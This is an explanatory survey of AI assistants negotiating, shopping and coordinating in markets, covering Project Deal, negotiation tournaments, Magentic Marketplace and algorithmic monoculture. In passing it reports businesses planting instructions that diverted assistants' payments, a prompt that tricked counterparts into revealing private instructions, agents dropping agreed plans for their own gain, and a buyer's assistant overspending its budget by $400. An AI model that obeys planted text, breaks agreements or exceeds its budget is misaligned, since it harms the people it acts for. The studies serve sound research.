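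Anthropic recruited 69 employees from its San Francisco office for the experiment and gave each a budget of $100. Claude interviewed them for less than ten minutes each about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their assistants should behave. Their answers became the assistants' instructions. For a week the assistants posted listings and bargained on Slack, a workplace chat service, where a program gave them turns at random. They couldn't consult the employees again, even to get a deal approved.

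The company ran four versions of the market at once, with the same people and belongings. In two of them, every assistant used Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's most capable model. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Opus or Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model. Participants didn't know that the models differed, or which market would count. The market that counted was one of the all-Opus ones, where the assistants made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, from more than 500 listed items.

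People were randomly assigned to Opus or Haiku, so differences between the two groups can't be explained by one having nicer belongings. People represented by Opus completed about two more deals each than those represented by Haiku. For the 44 items that sold in both mixed markets, once through each model, Opus got $3.64 more on average. Opus asked $60 for a lab-grown ruby, drew several bidders, and sold it for $65. Haiku asked $40 for the same ruby and accepted $35 after a buyer bargained.

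A broader estimate used all 782 deals from the four markets and allowed for the models on both sides. Sellers using Opus received $2.68 more for the same item, and buyers using Opus paid $2.45 less. Each difference was roughly an eighth of the average price, which was about $20. Opus also appeared about seven percentage points more likely to sell any given item, but this result was just short of statistical significance. Anthropic adds that the price estimates cover only completed deals. If Opus was better at finding promising counterparties, the estimates may overstate how much better it was at haggling.

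The participants mostly failed to notice the difference between the two models' deals. They rated Opus's deals 4.05 on average and Haiku's 4.06, on a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides. Twenty-eight people had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other. When they ranked the results without knowing which model had produced them, 17 preferred Opus's and 11 preferred Haiku's.

Twenty-eight people are too few to show that nobody can tell the difference, and the 17 to 11 split leans towards Opus. But these participants had an unusual chance to notice, because Anthropic showed them the outcomes of all four markets. Someone using a shopping assistant at home sees only one outcome, so if Celine's assistant had sold her bicycle for $38 at home, she would not have had the $65 price to compare it with.

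Instructions to be aggressive had no clear effect. One participant had asked for hard negotiation and low opening bids, while another wanted to seem nice and not be "a haggler". Aggressive sellers received about $6 more per item, but they had also asked for about $26 more. After Anthropic allowed for this, the difference shrank to about $1, which could easily be chance. Aggressive buyers didn't pay less, and aggressive sellers were no more likely to find a buyer. The participants chose their own instructions, so this comparison is weaker than the one between models. The assistants could clearly follow instructions about style, as Rowan's cowboy showed, so the aggressive ones may have sounded tougher without bargaining any better.

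The participants were all volunteers who worked for the company that made the assistants. They had little reason to cheat, since the amounts were small and they would see each other at the office afterwards. The assistants still made some odd mistakes. One bought its principal a snowboard identical to the one he already owned. Another, while arranging for someone to spend a day with a colleague's dog, apologised for a delay by saying it had been busy moving house.

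Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), a more controlled sequel, asked employees in six offices to trade books through their assistants. After a five-minute chat, an assistant comparing two books picked the one its principal preferred 61 percent of the time, where guessing would have scored 50 percent. The market fell short mainly because the assistants knew too little about their principals' tastes, and less because they traded badly. Anthropic then re-ran the markets dozens of times with different models and instructions. Again, the model affected negotiation results more than the instructions did.

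### Tournaments between models and between prompts

Simulations can repeat the same sale thousands of times, though the goods and the people are imaginary. Bergemann and colleagues had five models from 2025 negotiate over 600 product listings. Every model played both buyer and seller against every model, including itself, for a total of 15,000 negotiations of up to ten rounds each. The table shows the results, averaged over all opponents, for the 400 listings where some price would have benefited both sides.

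| Model | Share of the gain as buyer | Deals completed as buyer | Share of the gain as seller | Deals completed as seller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 47% | 98% | 77% | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 45% | 97% | 73% | 92% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 35% | 94% | 50% | 92% |
| GPT-4.1 | 34% | 94% | 58% | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24% | 86% | 58% | 95% |

Sellers usually did better than buyers, partly because the seller named the first price. Results also varied widely between models. o3 won the most from each deal and lost the fewest deals, though a tough negotiator might be expected to lose more. As a seller, it opened at about three times its minimum, compared with about twice for the other models. For Celine's bicycle, with its supposed minimum of $30, that would mean asking about $91 instead of about $60. It then lowered its price faster than any other seller, so buyers seldom walked away. As a buyer,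 it raised its offers more slowly than the rest.

As a buyer, Gemini 2.5 Flash conceded quickly and ended up with the smallest share of the gain and the fewest deals. Bergemann and colleagues think that a buyer who concedes quickly reveals what it is willing to pay. That is plausible, but the models differ in many ways besides their concessions, so the tournament can't isolate the cause.

The remaining 200 listings had no price that could benefit both sides, so the right outcome was no deal. Most models usually made none. But when o3 was the buyer, GPT-4.1 sold below its minimum in 11.5 percent of these negotiations and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 9.5 percent. When o3 was both buyer and seller, it never made such a deal. A principal whose assistant makes this mistake would have been better off with no assistant.

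The largest tournament tested different instructions on the same small model, GPT-4o-mini. For *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025), 253 people from more than 50 countries wrote prompts for negotiating assistants. Each assistant negotiated with all the others in three cases: a lease, a job offer and the sale of a chair. An early version of the study covered about 120,000 negotiations, and the published version covered more than 180,000, according to Walsh's *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations* (2026).

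The lease and the job offer involved several issues, so the parties could gain by trading concessions. For example, a tenant who cares more about moving in early than about the rent can accept a higher rent in exchange for an earlier date. Vaccaro and colleagues scored each prompt for warmth, meaning friendliness and attention to the other side's needs, and for dominance. Warm assistants reached more agreements and earned more overall in the lease and job negotiations. Within completed deals, however, they claimed less than cold ones, and dominant assistants claimed more.

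The winning prompt had the assistant work through its goals and possible concessions before making an offer. Another successful prompt had the assistant try to trick the other side into revealing its private instructions, a tactic that would rarely work on a person.

In Project Deal, by contrast, instructions to be aggressive made no clear difference, perhaps because Anthropic's employees mostly made only a remark or two in an interview, whereas the competitors could test and revise their prompts over several days. The competition also gave everyone the same model, so only their prompts could set entrants apart. When Anthropic varied both the model and the prompt in Project Swap, the model mattered more. A carefully written prompt may therefore help, but telling an assistant to "negotiate hard" is probably not enough.

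The results on warmth and concessions are more consistent than they first appear, because an assistant's friendliness doesn't determine how much it concedes. Gemini 2.5 Flash lost deals as a buyer despite conceding quickly, and warm assistants in the competition kept their counterparties talking. In both tournaments, assistants needed to keep the other side negotiating while defending their own price, and few did both well.

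Other work supports the finding that models differ in skill. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* reports that sellers with weaker assistants made up to 14 percent less profit than in negotiations between equals. One buyer's assistant, with $500 to spend on an iPhone listed at $1,000, negotiated the price down to $900 and bought the phone, going $400 over its budget. *PieArena* (2026), which compared over 25,000 negotiations between AI agents with 167 human sessions at a business school, found that the best agents had reached the level of MBA students.

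An assistant that gets good prices may still bargain differently from people. *LLM Rationalis?* (2025) had people and language models negotiate over the same house, which the buyer could purchase for at most $235,000 and the seller could sell for no less than $225,000. The people adapted to the situation and to each other, while the models tended to start from one end of the range and move towards a fixed point, even when the study changed which side had more power. A seller's assistant that behaves this way may not take into account that the seller, or the buyer, has to move by Friday.

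### Agreement without joint action

Once the two sides of a sale agree on a price, there is little left to coordinate. Many other dealings require each assistant to do its own part after agreeing. Ruth's assistant and its three counterparties could agree on half past eight, and the arrangement would still fail if hers then booked eight o'clock. Yao, Zou and Hawkins (2026), in *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard*, tested how often language models that reach an understanding in conversation go on to act on it.

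In their game, two assistants buy from a shared supply of materials such as wood, stone and gold. Each has a budget and its own projects, which the other can't see. A project might need three units of wood and two of stone and earn 50 points. The assistants exchange up to five messages each, then choose their purchases at the same time. If together they order more of any material than exists, neither gets any points. They repeat this for four rounds.

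Yao and colleagues used only puzzles that every model could solve on its first attempt when working alone with all the facts, so the difficulty of the arithmetic could not explain a pair's failure. They also varied how far the assistants' interests conflicted. In the most competitive version, the best joint result was worth half of what the two assistants could have earned if each had the supply to itself. In the fully compatible version, both could earn their maximum. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Qwen 3.5 Flash played 720 games, in pairs of the same model and in mixed pairs.

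Being able to exchange messages raised the pairs' earnings from 18 to 63 percent of the best possible joint score in the competitive version, and from 57 to 87 percent in the compatible version. But even with messages, the assistants reached the best joint result in only a third of the competitive rounds and 70 percent of the compatible ones. In 15.7 percent of all rounds, they ordered too much and earned nothing.

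Some failures came from settling too early. Suppose there are six units of wood, and one assistant's project needs four while the other's needs two. A fair-sounding equal split leaves the first assistant unable to finish its project and gives the second a unit it doesn't need. The assistants requested equal amounts in an eighth of the rounds, and nearly half of those rounds had a better solution. After a round with a poor but workable plan, pairs also repeated that plan 29 percent of the time, although they could have discussed a better one.

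In other cases, an assistant made an agreement and then did something else. Sometimes the assistant that had proposed a split recalculated its purchases without referring to its proposal. At other times, it found a more profitable option for itself and dropped the plan the other assistant had just accepted. A language model that reviewed the transcripts found abandoned agreements in 42 percent of the rounds where the pair ordered too much.

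Yao and colleagues interpret this mainly as a failure to act on the understanding the assistants reached in conversation. Part of it may be ordinary promise-breaking, since the messages weren't binding and an assistant could sometimes gain by taking more than its share. The researchers leave separating the two to later work. The difference matters because an assistant that loses track of an agreement may need a reminder, while one that breaks it for gain needs a penalty.

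To test one obvious fix, the researchers showed Qwen 3.5 Flash and GPT-5 mini each other's projects from the start. Excessive orders fell from 12.3 to 8.1 percent of rounds, and the average joint score rose from 80 to 85 percent of the maximum. Equal splits that wasted points almost disappeared, because both assistants could see the loss. Yet the pair reached the best result no more often than before. They stuck with poor plans twice as often as before and abandoned agreements nearly as often. In a much smaller trial of 12 games, the assistants also saw how many points each outcome was worth to the other. They reached the best result in 65 percent of rounds, the highest rate in the study.

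Two of the three models did better with a familiar partner. When one assistant lost its memory of earlier rounds, the share of best results fell by six to eight percentage points for GPT-5 mini and Qwen. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did no worse after the loss, perhaps because it used more of the available messages in each round. Pairs of different models sometimes did better than pairs of the same model. In competitive games, a pair of Sonnet and GPT-5 mini earned 80 percent of the maximum, compared with 64 percent for two Sonnets and 68 percent for two copies of GPT-5 mini.

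The study uses small models and a stylised game, and it has no human pairs for comparison, who might also split the wood equally. Writing down the agreed quantities and checking each order against them seems the most direct remedy, but the study doesn't test it. The formal offers in the Yale simulations serve a similar purpose for prices. Assistants arranging a dinner for four would also need a record of the time, the place and which of them will book.

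### Cheaper bargaining and unequal assistants

The argument for letting assistants bargain is that they save people effort. The average deal in the real Project Deal market was worth about $22. Few people would spend an evening haggling over something at that price, so without assistants many of those belongings would probably have gone unsold. Large firms have the same problem with small contracts. According to Vaccaro and colleagues, Walmart began using automated negotiation in 2022 for supplier agreements that its staff couldn't have renegotiated one by one. Forty-six percent of Anthropic's participants said they would pay for a service like Project Deal.

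These are signs of a real benefit, but Anthropic had no comparison market in which people traded without assistants. Opus users' two extra deals also don't show that better models create more trade, because users were competing for the same goods. An Opus user may just have bought the ruby before a Haiku user could.

The price advantage creates no new value, because every extra dollar for the seller comes from the buyer. By Anthropic's estimates, if Celine and Rowan both replaced Haiku with Opus, the seller's gain of $2.68 and the buyer's saving of $2.45 would nearly cancel out, moving the price by about 23 cents. Both would be paying for a more expensive model, and whichever of them went back to Haiku alone would get a worse price. This resembles the case of the firm owners who each gave their manager a distorted goal and all earned less.

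Both claims can be true of the same sale. Celine gains from selling her bicycle for $38, and she also loses $27 by having the weaker assistant. Using an assistant is worthwhile if the effort it saves outweighs the loss in price. For a $20 purchase that nobody would have bothered to negotiate, it probably does. For a car, a salary or a year's rent, people already negotiate for themselves, and an eighth of the price would be a lot to lose. With fixed prices, good and bad negotiators pay the same, and shops use them partly because haggling with every customer takes too long. If assistants make haggling quick and easy, some shops may prefer to find out what each customer will pay.

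In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) expect markets of AI agents to bring both better coordination and greater inequality. How much inequality grows will depend partly on whether good bargaining stays expensive. Cheap assistants can be trained to bargain better, though not yet on every measure at once. Bergemann and colleagues trained two small open models on examples of skilled negotiation and roughly doubled their share of the gain, but the models then completed fewer deals. Further training restored the number of deals but reduced the models' share somewhat.

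If people can see that their assistant is getting them worse prices, they can switch to another, which gives makers a reason to improve the weaker assistants. Project Deal suggests that this pressure may be slight, because satisfied users have no reason to switch. The fairness ratings would not have revealed the gap between Opus and Haiku. Anthropic found it by having both models sell the same items. Consumer groups could run this test on commercial assistants, but a person with only one bicycle to sell can't.

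## How many assistants search and choose in one market

An assistant has to choose a seller before it can negotiate a price. In a market with hundreds of sellers, this choice can matter more than the negotiation, because an assistant that negotiates well still gets a poor result if it picks a restaurant that doesn't serve what its principal wants. Other people's assistants are choosing at the same time, and if many pick the same small restaurant, most will have to go elsewhere.

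### Magentic Marketplace

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market that Microsoft published in October 2025. Assistants for 100 customers deal with the agents of 300 businesses, which are Mexican restaurants in one version and contractors in another. One customer, for example, wants crispy flautas at a restaurant with outdoor seating and live music. Her assistant searches a catalogue of names and short descriptions, writes to restaurants to ask about prices and amenities, receives formal proposals and pays for one.

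The researchers measured how well each purchase served the customer:

utility = V × F − P.

V is the value of the order to the customer, set at twice its average price. F is 1 if the purchase includes everything the customer asked for and 0 if anything is missing. P is the price paid. Suppose a customer wants flautas from a restaurant with live music, and flautas cost $11 on average. Buying them for $10 at a restaurant with live music gives her $22 − $10 = $12. Buying them for $10 at one without it gives her −$10, as if she had paid and eaten nothing. The total over all customers is *consumer welfare*, which leaves out the businesses' profits.

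Bansal and colleagues tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and three smaller open models, GPT-OSS-20b, Qwen3-14b and Qwen3-4b. When each assistant received the three best-matching businesses, the strongest models came close to the highest possible welfare. With an ordinary keyword search, the commercial models still did better than a shopper who buys from the cheapest restaurant with the right dishes and ignores the amenities, but generally no better than one who picks at random among restaurants that meet every requirement.

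Welfare fell for every model as the list of search results grew from three to 100, although a longer list ought to help an assistant, which doesn't get tired. In the restaurant market, welfare fell 4 percent with GPT-4o, 44 percent with GPT-5 on its minimal reasoning setting, and 65 percent with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, however many they could see. Gemini 2.5 Flash was the exception. Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace*, a shorter account of the same experiments, reports that this model contacted more than a hundred businesses and that its customers' total welfare still fell from about 1,700 to 1,350.

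Some businesses in the simulation also tried to manipulate the assistants with invented awards, fake reviews, warnings about food poisoning at rival restaurants, or text posing as instructions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 hardly reacted to any of this. GPT-4o and the smaller open models were much easier to fool, and planted instructions often diverted all their payments to the manipulator. A seller may not need such tricks. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) had an AI agent rewrite a product's description to appeal to AI shoppers. One rewrite significantly raised the product's market share in a quarter of their experiments.

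### First-proposal bias

Gemini's result is easier to understand if an assistant that writes to a hundred restaurants then buys from the first to answer. Bansal and colleagues found that the models did roughly this. When three proposals arrived one after another in the restaurant market, GPT-4o and Qwen3-4b always accepted the first. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 93 percent of cases, Gemini 2.5 Flash in 87 percent and GPT-OSS-20b in 80 percent.

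The researchers put the advantage of answering first at 10- to 30-fold, but it was only 4.5-fold when GPT-4.1 hired contractors, accepting the first proposal 60 percent of the time and the third 13 percent. The published rates are all multiples of one fifteenth, which suggests about 15 choices per model and market. The models clearly favor the first proposal, but the size of the advantage could easily change in a larger test.

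Taking the first offer does no harm when the offers are equally good, but it does when a worse one arrives first, which is more likely if the assistant has written to many unsuitable businesses. Bansal and colleagues suggest this as one reason longer lists reduced welfare, though they didn't test it separately.

The bias gives sellers more reason to spend money on answering quickly than on better food or lower prices. Suppose three restaurants compete for 100 customers whose assistants choose as GPT-OSS-20b did. The restaurant that answers first gets 80 orders, the second 13 and the third seven. If the third restaurant improves its food or cuts its prices but still answers last, most of the assistants will have bought elsewhere before they see its offer. If it buys a faster computer and answers first, its orders rise from seven to 80. A restaurant that checks whether it has flautas left before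 replying will also lose orders to one that promises them immediately.

None of this improves the meals, and after all three restaurants have paid for faster computers, one of them still comes first. They are in much the same position as the two firm owners who distorted their managers' goals, except that here the customers gain nothing either.

Most of the evidence on newer models concerns the order of a list, where the assistant sees all the options at once. Kireyev (2026), in *PriceBench*, gave 28 models thousands of choices between New York hotels. Five small, older models took the first-listed hotel in 88 to 100 percent of cases. The other 23, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, responded to the hotels' features. However, *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) reports a strong bias among AI shoppers towards whatever comes first. Choosing well from a list also doesn't guarantee that a model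 will wait to compare proposals. In the Magentic tests, the leading models chose almost evenly among three identical businesses in a list, but they took the first proposal they received.

Training can probably reduce the habit. In *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026), an untrained seller's agent immediately pursued one buyer because its opening offer of $10.50 was slightly higher than the others. After training, the agent first asked every buyer for the full list price of $34.99 to see how each would react. A buyer's assistant could likewise wait a minute and compare the proposals it has received.

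### Correlated choice

Each customer in the Magentic market wanted a different order, so they rarely competed for the same restaurant. In *When Shippers Become Algorithms*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) simulated a market where customers do compete for the same suppliers. Every day, 50 firms each had a load to send, and their assistants ranked three of 20 trucking companies. The platform offered each load to the first choice, then to the second and third if the earlier ones were full. A typical trucking company could carry only about two to four average loads a day.

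If the assistants had spread out evenly, each company would have received two or three first choices. On the first day, the most popular company received between 14 and 37 of the 50, depending on the run. These assistants used GPT-5.4 mini. When Ezaki and colleagues gave the same set of companies to Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, both models also chose the same company most often, the cheapest of the very reliable, established companies. Each assistant had made a sensible choice that would have worked well if the others had chosen differently.

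*Correlated choice* occurs when many assistants make similar decisions because they share a model, a prompt or a source of information. When the cause is a shared algorithm, researchers call it *algorithmic monoculture*, after the practice of planting one crop everywhere. Choices would still be somewhat correlated if the models were unrelated, because assistants reading the same prices and reliability scores might pick the same company.

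A small correlation is enough to cause large swings in demand. Suppose n assistants choose between two restaurants, and each picks the first with probability p. Let r be the correlation between any two assistants' choices, where 0 means that they are unrelated and 1 means that they are always the same. The variance of the number who pick the first restaurant is

np(1 − p)(1 + (n − 1)r).

Each of the n choices has a variance of p(1 − p). Each choice also has a covariance of r × p(1 − p) with each of the n − 1 others, which adds the second part.

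For 1,000 assistants and p = 0.5, the average is 500 customers whatever the value of r. If r = 0, the standard deviation is about 16, so the restaurant can expect between roughly 470 and 530 customers on most evenings. If r = 0.1, the standard deviation is about 159. If the restaurant has 550 seats and the totals follow a bell curve, independent assistants would overfill it on fewer than one evening in a thousand, and assistants with r = 0.1 on nearly two evenings in five.

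Yet a correlation of 0.1 would be hard to notice in any two assistants, because they would pick the same restaurant 55 percent of the time instead of 50. The effect is large because 1,000 assistants form almost half a million pairs. The swings are proportionally about as large as they would be with ten independent customers, and adding another million assistants would hardly reduce them.

The formula describes how demand varies from one occasion to another. If every assistant always prefers the first restaurant, p is high, and the owner can build a bigger dining room. Sudden shifts are harder to handle. When a new review or a model update moves many assistants together without warning, a seller could lose customers overnight without having changed anything. Allouah and colleagues saw such a shift when Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official version. The market shares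 of several products changed substantially, and the model went from favouring the bottom row of a shopping page to favouring the top row.

How much harm this does depends partly on whether the thing chosen is scarce. A thousand people can stream the same film, but they can't all eat at the same table. In hiring, a shared algorithm can also spread one mistake across many employers. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of two firms whose AI agents can judge applicants by their CVs or by their letters. If the firms use different sources, 73 percent of their hires are highly productive, compared with 69 percent if both use the same one.

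That is a modest loss, and some researchers think the wider worry is overdone. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) finds no grave risk to overall welfare in the hiring markets it models. Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan showed in 2021 that a shared algorithm can reduce welfare even if it is better than each firm's alternative. Yet in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026), Hedden and Raghavan conclude that several objections to algorithmic monoculture fail and that the rest aren't decisive. But a firm that shares a hiring algorithm can still fill its vacancies, whereas most of the 37 loads sent to one truck company had to go elsewhere.

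### How alike different models' choices are

Ballestero and colleagues compared 16 models with 301 people on 12 open questions, such as naming a city, a colour or a flower. One group only had to give a valid answer. A second earned a reward for matching an unseen partner's answer, and a third for giving a different one. The table shows how often two answers agreed.

| Task | Two people | Two copies of one model | Two different models |
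|---|---|---|---|
| Give any answer | 14% | 58% | 36% |
| Match the partner | 31% | 72% | 52% |
| Differ from the partner | 4% | 27% | 8% |

The models were much better than people at choosing the same answer as each other and much worse at choosing different ones. When they had to choose differently, their written reasoning showed that they usually understood the task and looked for an obscure answer, but copies of one model often settled on the same one. A principal who asks for a quiet, little-known restaurant could have the same problem if thousands of other assistants get the same request.

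These are agreement rates on simple questions, so we can't use them as r in the variance formula. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) does report correlations between the errors that GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini made when forecasting 568 events. They ranged from 0.74 to 0.82, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among people. Forecasting isn't the same as purchasing, but these correlations suggest that the 0.1 in the restaurant example is a cautious assumption.

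Models' mistakes overlap in other fields too. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time, and a vote among 15 models was less accurate than the best model alone. More accurate models may not solve the problem, because *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that their errors are more correlated.

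Some claims of similarity go too far, though. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026), Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues re-examined an influential study that had described language models as an "Artificial Hivemind". They show that software can rate answers expressing different ideas as similar simply because they respond to the same prompt. Some excess similarity remained after they allowed for this. When 15 models wrote metaphors about time, for instance, 80 percent of the answers compared it to a river.

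Models also differ in what they buy. On identical sets of hotels, Kireyev found that GPT-5.4 booked rooms at an average of $247 a night and Phi-4 Mini at $393. GPT-5.4 would pay about $107 for one more point in a hotel's review score, while the smallest version, GPT-5.4 Nano, would pay $500. In the shopping experiments, Claude Sonnet 4 chose one Fitbit watch 45 percent of the time, and GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose it about 25 percent of the time. For staplers, some brands received no sales.

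The two kinds of result are consistent if models agree when one option is clearly good on the listed features and differ when they have to trade one feature against another. Having several models in a market would then give some protection against the quirks of any one model, but it would not stop them all from choosing the same attractive bargain.

### Whether different users restore variety

One reply is that assistants serve different people. Omar is vegetarian, Lena works late and Tom likes to spend, so their assistants should choose different restaurants even if they all run on the same model.

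The best evidence for this comes from bargaining. In *Agentic Interactions*, Imas, Lee and Misra (2026) had people write instructions for buyers' and sellers' agents, and compared the results with negotiations between people. The agents' results varied at least as much as the people's. Who wrote the instructions mattered as much as, and often more than, the information or code that the agents shared. But a wide range of prices doesn't show that buyers choose different sellers. Ballestero and colleagues point out that a buyer and a seller have different roles and opposing interests, while the customers crowding into one restaurant all have the same role.

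In the freight market, the firms had different priorities from the start, but the first-day rush still happened. Ten firms cared most about cost, ten about reliability, and the rest about capacity, the type of route or a balance of everything. By the end of the month, the firms had separated somewhat by priority, with the cost-minded ones using cheap companies and the reliability-minded ones using expensive companies, but each group still tended to crowd onto a few favourites of its own.

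Ballestero and colleagues also gave each model the age, sex, occupation, ethnicity and education of real participants. This made the models' answers more like people's, but the models were still worse than people at avoiding each other's answers. Having each model list up to 100 possible answers and pick one at random worked better, reducing agreement between two copies of the same model to 12 percent. An assistant could likewise pick at random from a shortlist of restaurants that its principal would like about equally.

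Personal taste has to decide nearly all choices for the assistants to act almost independently. Suppose each assistant follows its model's shared default with probability c, and otherwise follows its own user's taste, which is unrelated to anyone else's. Two assistants' choices are then linked only when both follow the default, so their correlation is r = c². If the default decides 32 percent of choices, r is about 0.1. If it decides only 10 percent, r is 0.01, and the standard deviation for 1,000 assistants is 52, compared with 16 if they chose independently.

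Most requests leave much of the choice to the model's defaults. Kireyev notes that several hotels usually satisfy whatever the user has specified, and the model's preferences determine which one it picks. Many restaurants could fit Ruth's "not too expensive." Explicit instructions can help, but not with everything. When Allouah and colleagues told models to ignore a product's position on the page, the position still affected their choices.

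Mixing models had little effect on the freight market. When Ezaki and colleagues divided the firms among GPT, Claude and Gemini, the three most popular companies received 41 percent of first choices at the end of the month, compared with 46 percent when every firm used GPT. With only five runs of the mixed market, that difference could be chance.

When assistants were shown how much room each truck company had left, those choosing later in the day could see a company filling up and choose another. The top three's share fell to 29 percent, and the firms' average gain per shipment roughly doubled. Little of this gain came at the truck companies' expense, because loads that would otherwise have had no truck were now delivered.

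## Why a population of assistants can become unstable

The freight assistants did better once they could react to one another, because a firm choosing late in the day could see which truck companies were full. But reactions can also push a market further and further from a sensible outcome. In April 2011, two booksellers on Amazon used programs that set each seller's price based on the other's, and the asking price of a biology book reached $23.7 million.

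Michael Eisen, a biologist whose laboratory wanted a copy of Peter Lawrence's *The Making of a Fly*, recorded the prices in a blog post, *Amazon’s $23,698,655.93 book about flies* (2011), which the AI Incident Database reprints. Used copies started at $35.54. Only two sellers, profnath and bordeebook, offered new ones. Once a day, profnath's program set its price at 0.9983 times bordeebook's, just low enough to be the cheaper of the two. Some hours later, bordeebook's program set its price at 1.270589 times profnath's. A full round therefore multiplied both prices by

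0.9983 × 1.270589 ≈ 1.2684,

a rise of about 27 percent. Ten rounds multiply a price by 1.2684¹⁰, or about 10.8. When Eisen began to see the pattern, bordeebook was asking $3,536,675.57, and eight rounds later its price peaked at $23,698,655.93, plus $3.99 for shipping. The next day profnath's price dropped to $106.23, presumably because somebody had finally looked at it, and bordeebook's followed to $134.97. At one round a day, a climb from $134.97 to the peak would take about seven weeks.

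Neither rule was foolish on its own. Profnath wanted to be slightly cheaper than its rival. Eisen guessed that bordeebook didn't own the book and relied on its many good reviews to attract a buyer. If so, it had to charge more than profnath to cover the cost of buying profnath's copy. Together the two rules formed a *feedback loop*, in which one agent's action changes what others do, which in turn changes its own next action. The product of the two multipliers determines whether the price rises or falls. If each seller had undercut the other by 0.17 percent, the price would have fallen by about a third of a percent each round.

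### Several equilibria, endless cycles and chaos

The price of the fly book was absurd, but anyone who knew both multipliers could have predicted it to five significant digits. People who call a group of interacting programs unpredictable usually mean something else, and they use the word for at least three kinds of behaviour.

A group may have several equilibria, just as drivers could all keep left or all keep right. Nobody can tell beforehand which one the group will reach, but once it settles, its behaviour is steady and easy to predict.

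A group's choices may also cycle. In rock-paper-scissors, players who have met a lot of rock switch to paper, which makes scissors attractive, and then rock again. Wang, Xu and Zhou (2014), in *Social cycling and conditional responses in the Rock-Paper-Scissors game*, had people play the game repeatedly against randomly chosen partners. The mix of choices in the group kept cycling, although it should show no pattern in the Nash equilibrium, where every player chooses at random. Someone who knows where a group is in such a cycle can predict what comes next, even though the group never settles.

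*Chaos*, in the mathematical sense, is harder to plan for than a cycle. A chaotic system follows fixed rules with no randomness, but tiny differences in its starting point grow until they dominate. If differences double every evening, an error of one part in a thousand in counting tonight's diners makes the forecast useless after about ten evenings. Counting a thousand times more accurately would extend the forecast by only about ten more evenings. A restaurant can plan its staffing around a cycle, but in a chaotic market it could not practically collect enough data to predict how many waiters it will need next month.

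### Acting on old information

Between 1988 and 1991, Bernardo Huberman, Tad Hogg and Jeffrey Kephart of Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center studied how cycles and chaos arise among agents that compete for limited resources and learn late what the others are doing. Their model was meant for computer programs looking for a machine with spare capacity, but it fits diners just as well.

Imagine a town where everybody eats at either the Anchor or the Bell, two equally good restaurants, and where assistants keep moving bookings to whichever looks less crowded. The model, which Youssefmir and Huberman, in *Clustered Volatility in Multiagent Dynamics*, write with slightly different letters, is

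df/dt = a [P(f(t − T)) − f(t)].

Here f(t) is the share of assistants with a booking at the Anchor at time t, and df/dt is how fast that share is changing. The rate a is how often each assistant reconsiders its booking, on average. Assistants reconsider at random moments, so only a few do so at once. T is the age of their information. If the page showing how busy the restaurants are is an hour old, the assistants see f(t − T), the Anchor's share an hour ago. P is the probability that a reconsidering assistant chooses the Anchor, given what it sees. Under this equation, the Anchor's share moves towards P at a speed set by how often assistants reconsider.

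The share does not change where P(f) = f, which for two equally good restaurants is at one half. Its behavior near this balance point depends on how sharply the assistants respond to a crowd. Let the slope of P there be −k. If k is 2 and the page shows the Anchor with 55 percent of the diners instead of 50, only 40 percent of the assistants that reconsider will choose it.

This strong response is useful when the information is fresh. Suppose assistants reconsider once an hour and a concert next door leaves the Anchor 5 points too full. The excess halves in about 14 minutes, and a larger k would remove it faster. But if the page is an hour and a half old, assistants keep leaving the Anchor long after the crowd has gone, because the page still shows the crowd. By the time they see that the Anchor is quiet, the Bell is overfull. They then start moving back, and again do so for too long. Each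 swing is larger than the last until nearly every assistant that reconsiders makes the same choice, at which point the swings stop growing.

The delay at which this begins follows from the equation. Write x for the distance from the balance point. For small distances,

dx/dt = −a x(t) − a k x(t − T).

At the threshold, x neither grows nor dies away but swings like cos(ωt), where ω is the speed of the swing. Putting this into the equation gives two conditions, cos(ωT) = −1/k and ω = a√(k² − 1), and therefore

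critical delay = arccos(−1/k) / (a√(k² − 1)).

If k is 1 or less, no delay can start an oscillation. The table shows other cases for assistants that reconsider once an hour.

| Strength of response, k | Critical delay | Length of one full swing |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 3.9 hours | 9.5 hours |
| 2 | 1.2 hours | 3.6 hours |
| 4 | 28 minutes | 1.6 hours |
| 10 | 10 minutes | 38 minutes |

Reconsidering more often makes instability more likely. A person might check a booking once in an evening, but an assistant can easily check it every ten minutes. With k at 2, checking that often cuts the critical delay from 1.2 hours to 12 minutes, so a page that was updated often enough to avoid instability among people may still cause it among their assistants.

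Better judgement can have the same effect. Youssefmir and Huberman compute P from the difference between the two payoffs, divided by σ, the uncertainty in each agent's estimate of them. Near the balance point of two equally good restaurants, halving σ doubles k. Assistants that can tell which restaurant is slightly quieter all choose it, while the mistakes of less accurate assistants divide them more evenly. *Beliefs and Cooperation*, which studies agents deciding whether to contribute to a common good, likewise finds that enough uncertainty stabilises a group of opportunists whatever the delay. The result doesn't depend on the exact shape of P. According to *Delayed Repression and Emergent Instability in Adaptive Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a system with any S-shaped response starts to cycle at a critical delay, which is shorter when the response is sharper.

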